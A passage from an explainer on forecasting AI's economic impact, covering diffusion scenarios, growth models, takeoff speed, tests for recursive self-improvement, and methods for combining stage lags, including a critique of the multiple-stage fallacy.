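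Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that investors worldwide can finance computing and that builders can install it in a year or two. That installation time is optimistic where a data centre waits several years for electricity. If the supply of capital responds to higher returns a third as strongly as they assume, GDP in 2030 is 6.4% above the path without AI in the substantial scenario and 21.3% above it in the extreme one.

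#### Working out the diffusion path

Diffusion follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so the logarithm of the odds, d ÷ (1 − d), rises by the same amount every year. In the substantial scenario, the odds rise sixfold in three and a half years, from 0.1 ÷ 0.9 to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, so the speed is ln(6) ÷ 3.5, or 0.51 a year. Diffusion reaches one half when the odds reach 1, nine times their starting value. This takes ln(9) ÷ 0.51, or 4.3 years from mid-2026.

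The next table repeats the calculation for all three scenarios. Its last two rows use the approximate formula for TFP.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion, per year | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Diffusion in mid-2027 | 12% | 16% | 19% |
| Diffusion reaches one half | End of 2035 | Late 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| TFP gain by mid-2027 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| TFP gain reaches 1% | Early 2031 | Early 2028 | Early 2027 |

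The modest and extreme scenarios reach a 1% gain four years apart. But the modest and substantial scenarios differ by only 0.3 percentage points of TFP in mid-2027, too little to notice in national statistics. Surveys of how much work people do with AI could show the difference sooner.

The starting values are also uncertain. In the survey of American workers, AI helped with 6.3% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, over four times the model's 1.4%. The figures differ partly because Korinek and colleagues count AI assistance at half weight when they estimate m and ignore tasks for which people rarely use AI. Workers also said that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours. If all that time had gone into producing more, TFP would already be about 1.3% higher, compared with 0.3% in the model's substantial scenario. The weak links in software are one reason to doubt that all the saved time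 went into producing more.

#### What the scenarios leave open

Because m and d always enter the model as a product, different combinations of the two can have the same economic effect. For example, AI that affects half of all tasks, with 24% diffusion, has the same effect as AI that affects 30% of tasks, with 40% diffusion. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from output alone whether weak technology or slow diffusion is limiting the gains. Anyone who expects rapid progress in AI but slow diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can combine columns, taking technology from the extreme scenario and diffusion from the modest one. This combination raises TFP by about 4.8%, a third of the gain when diffusion is also extreme.

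The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say the scenarios are not predictions, but people may still read them that way. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting in Bangkok that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, the figure in the extreme scenario. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explained that the figure was not a forecast.

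The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, also has an interest in the answer. It belongs to Anthropic, which makes Claude and benefits if investors expect large effects, though the paper also gives unwelcome results, such as high unemployment. The estimate of m relies on how people use Claude. The equations and inputs are public, so others can change them. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

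AI has a small effect on progress in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, it adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. The model leaves out advances in robotics and the possibility that research by AI improves AI itself.

### Adding investment and feedback

Korinek and colleagues choose the paths of m, d and a in advance. In GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, the pace of automation depends on the economy itself. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and on research into better hardware and software. More computing power and better software let AI do more tasks, which raises output. Investors spend some of that output on more computing power.

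Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with the standard settings, this loop can push growth above 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate about 50% to 70% of tasks.

The dates are most sensitive to how much computing power it takes to automate all work. If the requirement is a thousand times higher, the same tasks can't be automated until there is much more hardware and better software. The dates also depend on the elasticity of substitution. When tasks are harder to substitute for one another, automating the early ones brings a lower return and leaves less money for the next round. Users can also add frictions that slow the acceleration, such as the cost of moving workers between tasks.

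In both GATE and the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth is far above normal when AI does about 30% of the work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models represent the economy as a set of tasks in similar ways. Both results also depend on rapid automation. If AI raised GDP by the same 32% over 30 years, it would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

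A RAND simulation compared economic growth in an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers completely, and a "Tool World", where it only assists them. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, but the median difference was 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast runs pulled up the average. RAND treats the result as an upper limit because the simulation assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully.

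GATE has its own optimistic assumption that AI automates a task once there is enough computing power, so a forecaster who expects delays from robot factories, regulators or reluctant customers has to add them.

### Could growth reach double digits?

Several people in the AI industry expect economic growth far above anything a rich country has sustained. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists some of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, thought 30% or more was possible. Economists' early forecasts were much lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023 that would add 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth.

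The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas responded to the industry's predictions in the September 2026 essay that OODA Loop summarises. They conclude that double-digit growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

Such growth requires that AI can do a large share of work, that firms hand that work over within a few years, that each task becomes much cheaper, and that investors supply the capital. The table uses the equations of Korinek and colleagues to test these conditions one at a time. It starts from the extreme scenario and changes one input in each row. To keep the calculation simple, it assumes that workers change occupations without delay, which raises growth to 19% from the published 15%.

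| Change to the extreme scenario | GDP growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Diffusion reaches 20%, not 60% | 6% |
| AI affects 20% of tasks, not 50% | 7% |
| The gain per task stays at 0.30 | 14% |
| The supply of capital responds a third as strongly | 13% |

Either slow diffusion or AI that can do too few tasks is enough on its own to prevent double-digit growth. Growth stays in double digits under each of the other two changes, but if delays in changing jobs reduced it in proportion, it would be about 11% in both cases, and a small further reduction would bring it below 10%. Saving labour cheaply matters less than one might expect because, in this model, automation attracts so much new capital.

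Growth that fast would also be hard to sustain. In the model, people can use AI only for office, sales, professional and management work, which makes up about 62% of all work. In the extreme scenario, they already use it for almost half of that by 2030. Once they use it for the rest, further growth has to come from larger gains per task, robots or new inventions.

#### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that economists assume too much human work will remain. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will arrive sooner than Jones allows, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey similarly argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, so it may not persuade someone who expects AI to do almost everything a person can.

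A different reply is that AI could expand the supply of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base the argument for explosive growth on companies' ability to copy AI workers. A richer economy does not automatically have more people, but it can build more computers to run more AI workers, which then make it richer still. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled out growth about ten times faster than today's.

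These replies are convincing about what could eventually happen, but less so about the next decade. Copying AI workers does little for physical tasks until factories have built enough robots, and an obstacle that doesn't prevent fast growth permanently may still delay it by 20 years. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten that delay.

Some participants in this debate have bet on it. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. One side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. That side staked $60,000 in total, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning, so Moll and Ho presumably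 think the chance is lower. The bet is only a rough guide to their beliefs, since money would mean less to the winners in an economy that had become so much richer.

The extreme scenario would only just win the bet, and AI could change people's lives greatly without meeting the bet's terms. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing rich and poor countries today, but a weak one when comparing possible futures with different technologies. A forecaster who cares about health or working hours should therefore forecast those directly.

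### Productivity and jobs so far

American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think most of the increase began before firms were using generative AI widely. So far they find only small effects from AI on productivity and jobs, though there is some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. But they expect AI's effects on productivity to become large and persistent, and they think most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

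Verschuere and Cameron see much larger effects already. They calculate that the sectors most exposed to AI are 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, and that output is $642 billion, or about 2% of GDP, above its earlier trend. Jobs in those sectors are about 2.9 million below their pre-pandemic path, mostly because employers have hired fewer people rather than laid people off.

Verschuere and Cameron's calculation does not establish that AI was the cause. The most exposed sectors include technology and finance, which could have done well after 2022 for other reasons, and the pandemic makes earlier trends a poor baseline. An effect of 2% of GDP is also hard to reconcile with the small share of working hours in which people use AI. Verschuere and Cameron disclose that the trading firm they work for may itself hold shares in AI companies. The Federal Reserve paper is the better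 guide to what has happened so far, although its authors finished most of their analysis in June 2026.

The finding about hiring is still useful to a forecaster. If employers respond to AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, the number of young people starting work in an occupation will fall well before the unemployment rate rises. Employers might also stop hiring because interest rates have gone up, so forecasters should compare the occupation with similar ones in which people use AI less.

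CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time. If the gain comes later than the office expects, tax revenue will fall short of the forecast in the meantime, even if the gain is eventually as large as predicted.

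## Whether capable AI would shorten the stages

American factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because people had to work out how to organise production around them. An AI that could do a whole job might work out this kind of reorganisation for itself. If so, forecasts based on the lags of past technologies would overestimate the lag for AI.

### AI as a new hire

An ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. In a LessWrong discussion of long timelines, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety, argued that neither need would hold back an AI able to do almost every part of a human job better and more cheaply. It could join the labour market as a highly skilled immigrant does, filling an existing role within weeks. It could also found companies, build factories and sell products, so it wouldn't have to wait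 for established firms to adopt it.

In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes compares such systems to a growing population. When more people arrive in a country, demand and production rise, and many products become cheaper. He expects the same with AIs. A commenter objected that people buy things for their own sake, whereas an AI would normally spend money to earn its owner a return. Byrnes replied that ambitious projects, such as curing cancer, could also provide demand. That is plausible, but someone still has to want the project enough to pay for it.

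Byrnes doesn't think today's systems are like this, and he expects that building such systems would require a new kind of learning algorithm. His argument is therefore about what would happen after AI gains a capability that may be some way off.

The comparison with immigrants also implies some delays. A surgeon who moves to the United States, however skilled, usually needs exams and further training before she can operate. AI workers need computing capacity, so hiring a million of them could mean waiting for data centres to be built. If AI workers fill existing roles, the firm stays organised as it was, and the larger gains from reorganising still come later, unless the AI does the reorganising too.

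### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Tom Davidson drafted an influential model of these questions for Open Philanthropy in 2023. He separated capability takeoff (how quickly AI improves around human level) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on the world grow). He measured capability takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them.

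The model is "compute-centric" because AI's abilities depend on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% of tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. At a constant growth rate, that takes:

years of takeoff = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Takeoff lasts 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold and might reach a hundredfold. Assuming AGI arrived by 2100, he gave takeoff a 50% chance of lasting less than three years and a 20% chance of lasting more than ten.

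Feedback explains much of this speed. As AI does more of the research on algorithms and chips, both improve faster, and these improvements soon let AI do still more of it. Davidson guessed that by the start of takeoff AI would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation made takeoff about two and a half times as fast.

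He expected the impact to take longer. If AI stayed under human control, he thought it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. He thought workers and firms facing replacement would resist, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions. He was unsure of this, partly because a developer might keep its best systems for its own research and then release much more capable ones all at once. Within AI research, he expected impact to follow capability closely.

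Faster AI research makes a capability arrive earlier, but it doesn't automatically shorten the lags that follow and may lengthen them. Suppose a law permitting AI diagnosis will take effect in 2036 whatever happens. If the capability arrives in 2029 instead of 2032, the lag grows from four years to seven, and patients get the service no sooner.

#### What later models changed

In 2025, researchers at Forethought studied whether better software could keep AI progress accelerating without more chips. A 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists also included feedback through the wider economy, as Epoch AI's GATE model does.

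In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years. It expects the resulting systems to overturn most current estimates of what AI can't do.

Forethought has also compared a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely capable systems, with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI transforms many industries before such systems exist. It thinks the case for planning mainly around a silent explosion is weak, partly because technologies rarely improve in large jumps. Surveys of AI adoption would give forecasters little warning of a silent explosion.

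### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI now helps with AI research, but that alone doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and adds that improving one component may not improve a system's general research ability.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a stricter test. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. This requires:

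return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to better algorithms > 1

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Even full automation of AI research may fail the test, because the difficulty of finding new ideas can grow faster than the abilities of the AI systems doing the research.

The economists estimate the return to research by comparing growth rates. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1. For the last term, they measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and get about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

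The best available estimate is lower, at about a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because people overestimate their own gains and labour is only one input to research.

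Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The economists also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. At that rate, if research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If effort instead grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. The average may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain.

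In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is weak evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but it is not evidence that the loop won't become self-sustaining later.

#### What the developers report

Much of the other evidence is developers' measurements of their own work, which outsiders can't easily check. Cunningham and colleagues quote several from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

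OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

These figures are good evidence that developers use AI heavily and find it worth paying for. They are weaker evidence of faster discovery, because spending is an input and more code doesn't necessarily mean better ideas. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. In the developers' tests, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging.

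AI may make the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. Progress would jump while the easy improvements lasted, then slow down again. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no researcher can do more than double its speed on that chip.

Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, but slowly at others. A forecaster might then move the capability date for a coding agent several years earlier without changing the date for a warehouse robot.

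### How much of the path can AI speed up?

The arithmetic of weak links also applies to time. If AI makes a share s of a path k times as fast, and the steps come one after another:

new length = old length × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Suppose AI can make half of a ten-year path go ten times faster. That half shrinks from five years to six months, but the other half still takes five years, for a total of 5.5 years. Even an infinitely fast AI would only reduce the total to five years. If AI could make 90% of the path go ten times faster, the total would be 1.9 years. As with growth, the disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the path AI can speed up.

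The saving is even smaller when stages run in parallel. If building a factory takes five years and getting permission takes four, cutting construction to one year brings the opening forward by only one year.

The table gives a judgement about each stage.

| Stage | What AI could shorten | What would speed up less | Evidence of shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Coding, analysis, choosing experiments | Laboratory work, large training runs | Faster progress with the same staff and computing power |
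| Product testing | Simulation, fixing faults, integration | Road miles, clinical trials, a full year of use | Less time from demonstration to renewed contracts |
| Financing | Planning and checking projects | Proof that customers will pay | Investors commit sooner to unproven products |
| Manufacture | Factory design, scheduling | Construction, deliveries of turbines and gears | Less time from finished design to full output |
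| Public acceptance | Preparing applications and evidence | Hearings, elections, court rulings on liability | Faster permission, with no rise in reversals |
| Adoption | Connecting systems, instructing staff | Owners' willingness to hand over responsibility | Firms give AI whole jobs within months |
| Measured effects | Redesigning work, analysing data | Workers changing occupation, official statistics | Output per hour rises soon after adoption |

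The new-hire argument is most convincing for adoption. Forethought suggests people may let AI assistants choose their tools and handle the work of switching. But somebody has to be responsible for an AI's mistakes, and a firm may want years of experience before it accepts that risk.

Much of the knowledge needed for physical work is hard to write down. Wyclif's Dust, a personal blog, uses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people reveal only in practice, and gives plumbing as an example of work that is harder to learn from text. Robots could learn by practising and share what they learned with every copy. But large numbers of them would need to be working first, so this stage depends on how fast manufacturers can build them.

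The two sides also disagree about how much regulators' safety limits would slow the adoption of AI. The AI Futures Project answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point about these limits with the example of the social network X, which released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, that led it to call itself "MechaHitler". Both sides can be right, because X needed nobody's approval to release its update, while a company needs approval to sell an AI that diagnoses cancer. The rules that apply to a product are therefore a better guide to its lag than how cautious AI companies are in general.

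Byrnes adds that governments find it harder to regulate research inside a company than products the public uses. The need for permission could therefore delay the effects of AI for years while doing little to slow the development of its capabilities.

### Two versions of the forecast

Forecasters who disagree about whether capable AI would shorten the stages can give dates decades apart. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett's median date for American economic growth above 5% was between 2035 and 2040, and Ege Erdil's was between 2055 and 2060. Erdil thought AI would find common sense and routine physical tasks harder than mathematics or coding.

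It is better to build two complete versions of the forecast and give each a probability. In the slow version, AI is a tool and the lags are based on history. In the fast version, AI can take over whole jobs and help with the later stages, so several lags shorten together. The forecaster shouldn't take some stages from one version and some from the other without a reason, because the same ability would speed up many of the stages.

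Suppose the capability arrives at the start of 2030. The slow version has a 70% weight and a total lag of 10 to 30 years, and the fast version has a 30% weight and a total lag of 2 to 6 years. For simplicity, every lag within a range is equally likely. Averaging the ends of the two ranges with these weights gives a single range of 7.6 to 22.8 years.

| When the effect arrives | Two weighted versions | One averaged lag |
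|---|---|---|
| Before 2036 | 30% | 0% |
| 2036–2039 | 0% | 16% |
| 2040 to late 2052 | 45% | 84% |
| Later | 25% | 0% |

The averaged lag rules out both the early and the late dates, which together have a 55% chance in the weighted forecast. A government that used the averaged lag would have no reason to prepare for large effects before 2036.

The weights are a matter of judgement. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. Those figures are a useful starting point, but they concern only the speed of AI progress. The fast version also requires firms, regulators and builders to move quickly, so a forecaster needs separate evidence from the later stages before giving that version a high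 weight.

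## Combining the stages into a range of dates

In both the slow and the fast version of a forecast, the forecaster has to combine the estimates for each stage into one range of dates. The rule for combining them depends on how the stages connect. The table applies each rule to two stages that take three and five years.

| How the stages connect | Rule | Total |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | a + b | 8 years |
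| In parallel, with both required | The larger of a and b | 5 years |
| Alternatives, with either one enough | The smaller of a and b | 3 years |
| In sequence, but overlapping by two years | a + b − overlap | 6 years |

The last rule applies to forecasters who have estimated how long each stage takes from start to finish. Lags already exclude the overlap, so subtracting it would make the total too short.

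When the lengths are uncertain, applying the rules to a best guess for each stage can give the wrong answer. Suppose AI diagnosis needs both legal permission and liability rules, and each has a 50% chance of being ready within four years. Four years looks like a sensible median for the pair. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is only 25%. With a third requirement of the same kind, it is 12.5%. If either one were enough, the chance would be 75%. For independent stages:

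chance that all have finished by a date = product of their separate chances

chance that at least one has finished = 1 − product of the chances that each has not

### Simulation

Most diagrams mix several kinds of connection, and then it is easier to let a computer imagine thousands of possible futures than to find a formula. The method has five steps:

1. Give each stage a range of possible lags, say how likely each part of the range is, and add a chance that the stage never finishes.
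2. Draw one lag at random for each stage. If several stages depend on the same thing, such as interest rates, draw that first and then draw lags that fit it.
3. Combine the lags with the rules in the table to get one possible date.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Put the results in order, with the runs that never finish at the end. The middle result is the median, and the share of runs that finish before a given year is the chance of the effect by then.

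In the second step, the computer also chooses between the slow and fast versions of the forecast. If the fast version has a 30% weight, the computer picks it in about 30% of runs and takes every lag in those runs from the fast ranges.

With 10,000 runs, random error in an estimated probability will rarely exceed one percentage point. More runs would make the answer look more precise without correcting the forecaster's guesses, which are almost always the larger source of error.

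### A warehouse robot in four stages

Suppose research on a warehouse robot is complete and four stages remain. The means and standard deviations in this example are made up. The standard deviation measures how spread out the outcomes are. On a bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

| Stage | Mean lag | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
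| Product testing | 2 years | 1 year |
| Financing | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Manufacture | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Adoption | 4 years | 2 years |

Means always add, so the average total is 10 years. The spread depends on whether slow stages tend to come together. If the four lags are independent, a slow factory will often be offset by quick adoption, and the standard deviation of the total is:

√(1² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 2²) = √7.5 = 2.7 years

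If the lags move together completely, nothing offsets anything and the standard deviations simply add up to 5 years. Correlation measures how closely the lags move together, from 0 for unrelated lags to 1 for lags that move in step. When every pair of stages has the same correlation:

standard deviation of the total = √(7.5 + 17.5 × correlation)

The next table treats the total as a normal curve.

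| Correlation | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of outcomes | Chance of finishing within 7 years | Chance of taking over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 years | 6.5 to 13.5 years | 14% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 years | 4.8 to 15.2 years | 23% | 11% |
| 1 | 5.0 years | 3.6 to 16.4 years | 27% | 16% |

A forecaster who assumes independence without checking will therefore usually give too narrow a range. The chance of finishing within seven years nearly doubles from the first row to the last, and the chance of taking more than 15 years rises almost fivefold, even though the estimates for the individual stages stay the same.

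The lengths of the stages are probably somewhat correlated. High interest rates make it harder to finance a factory and put customers off buying the robots. A design that often breaks down takes longer to test, needs changes on the production line and gets a poor reputation. A few of the correlations are negative. If testing takes longer, the company has more time to prepare its factory, so manufacture may then take less time. A correlation of −0.5 between those two stages, with the others independent, cuts the standard deviation from 2.7 years to 2.4.

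Historical data can only roughly indicate the size of the correlation. A forecaster could check whether the energy technologies that were slow to reach the market were also slow to spread, but the study covers only 13 of them. With so few cases, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.8. It is more useful to run the simulation with several correlations and report how much the range of dates changes.

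The normal curve is an approximation. In the last row, it gives a 2% chance that the total is less than zero, which is impossible. Real lags also tend to have a long tail of very late outcomes. A lognormal curve has such a tail and never goes below zero. In the fully correlated case, it gives a 30% chance of finishing within seven years and a median of 8.9 years.

#### When a stage may never finish

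In the calculations so far, every stage eventually finishes. Suppose instead that each of the four stages has a 10% chance of never finishing, given that the earlier ones have finished. The chance that the robots ever reach the outcome is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With independent lags, the chance of reaching it within seven years falls from 14% to 9%, and the time until the outcome is more likely than not to have happened rises from 10 years to 12.

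The words "given that the earlier ones have finished" matter because, if a forecaster instead estimated each 10% chance of failure separately, the chance that all four stages succeed would depend on how much the failures overlap. It would be 90% if the same problem, such as a grip that never becomes reliable, caused all four failures, and 60% if no two failures could happen together.

#### Why medians do not add

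People often estimate the total time by adding the median of each stage, which works for symmetrical curves but not for lopsided ones. For example, a stage with an exponential lag has the same chance of finishing next month however long it has already lasted. If its mean is three years, its median is 2.1 years, because a few very long waits pull up the mean.

Two independent lags of this kind have a combined median of about 5.0 years, while their medians add up to 4.2, and the chance that both finish within 4.2 years is 40%. Four such lags in a row have a combined median of 11.0 years, while their medians add up to 8.3, and the chance of finishing within 8.3 years is 30%. Adding medians can also overestimate the total. In the energy study, the sum of the medians for the two parts was four years longer than the median for the whole path.

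Adding up all the optimistic ends of the ranges, or all the pessimistic ends, causes a similar problem. For the warehouse robot, this gives a range of 3.6 to 16.4 years, which is right only if all four stages are fast together or slow together.

### Ten probabilities multiplied

Some forecasters estimate the chance that every stage will be complete by a fixed year, without estimating the lags between stages. They give each stage a probability and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example in AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest. It estimates the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with a ceiling of $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. It names ten conditions for this outcome.

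| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
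| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The arithmetic is correct. The running-cost condition lowers the total the most, since the total would be 2.5% without it. The last five conditions together reduce the total by a little over 60%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low number, but they defend the method. Each probability assumes that the world is otherwise on track. For example, they think chip factories and power stations would be built much faster in such a world than they otherwise expect, and their 46% for this condition reflects that. They also say they described the conditions generally enough to cover different technical routes. They still expect stunning progress in AI within 20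 years and give their demanding outcome a 41% chance by 2100.

#### The replies

Critics made several objections, and Sanders answered many of them. One critic argued that conditions can compensate for one another. If researchers find a very efficient algorithm, AI needs fewer chips and costs less to run. A war that delays chip production by three years does not prevent the outcome if everything else is five years early. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five uncertain numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2.

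The warehouse robot example shows the same mistake. If the lags are independent and follow normal curves, each stage has a 50% chance of finishing within its own mean lag, and the chance that all four do is about 6%. But the whole path has a 50% chance of finishing within 10 years, the sum of those means, because an early stage can offset a late one.

Sanders replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier ones, and that the running-cost estimate already covered a wide range of computing needs. The critic accepted the second point but was still unsure what the separate probabilities for algorithms and learning meant. Sanders also said the learning condition depended heavily on when the system was invented, because one invented late in the period would have only a few years to learn nearly every human job. A simulation can account for this by drawing a date for the invention,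 adding a lag for learning, and checking whether the result is before 2043.

Another objection was that each probability might not fully account for earlier conditions. One of the probabilities is a 30% chance that wars derail progress, largely because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan. But an earlier condition requires chip production to have grown massively, and Taiwan would probably matter less if that had happened. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimate might have relied too much on where factories are today.

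The list also includes five events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up. A critic suggested adding three: an international race to build AGI, an expensive early system that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has an independent 5% chance of letting the world meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, the total probability rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including them was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The critic conceded that it is easier to imagine an event that delays progress past the deadline than one that speeds it up enough to meet it, because a world that would otherwise miss the deadline may miss it by decades.

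Sanders thought the deepest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself. If AI improves itself rapidly, algorithms, running costs, robots and chip production could all improve together, so success in one would make success in the others much more likely.

The 0.4% estimate also depends partly on the choice of outcome. Some readers cared about any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, even if it was expensive to run and had no robots. Dropping the conditions on running costs and robots raises the estimate to about 4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a good case that cheap automation of nearly all work will take longer than AGI itself. Their 0.4% estimate is much less convincing, because they treat several quantities that can make up for one another as separate requirements.

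### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had already named this kind of error. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* describes how someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. The complaint is that this procedure can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that have happened.

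His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. If the last two were still even chances, he had a 25% chance of the nomination, but traders on prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has just won four hard contests is probably stronger than he seemed beforehand, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been much higher.

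One surprising result cannot prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver himself thought it was. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Raising each of the six stages from 50% to 70% gives 12%, so a modest error at every stage can produce a large one in the total. The stages organised a guess and had little data behind them. Silver admitted that he had not built a real statistical model, and Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*.

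*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of three errors. The first is to estimate each stage as it looks today, without assuming that the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose a robot's testing, financing and adoption all depend only on whether a new gripper works, which has a 50% chance. Judged separately, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The true chance is 50%, because if the robot passes its tests, the gripper works and the other two stages are certain to succeed. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to assume earlier success rarely adjust their estimates enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

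The second error is to ignore alternative routes. In the diagrams for AI products, this means treating a stage as required when a developer or customer could skip it.

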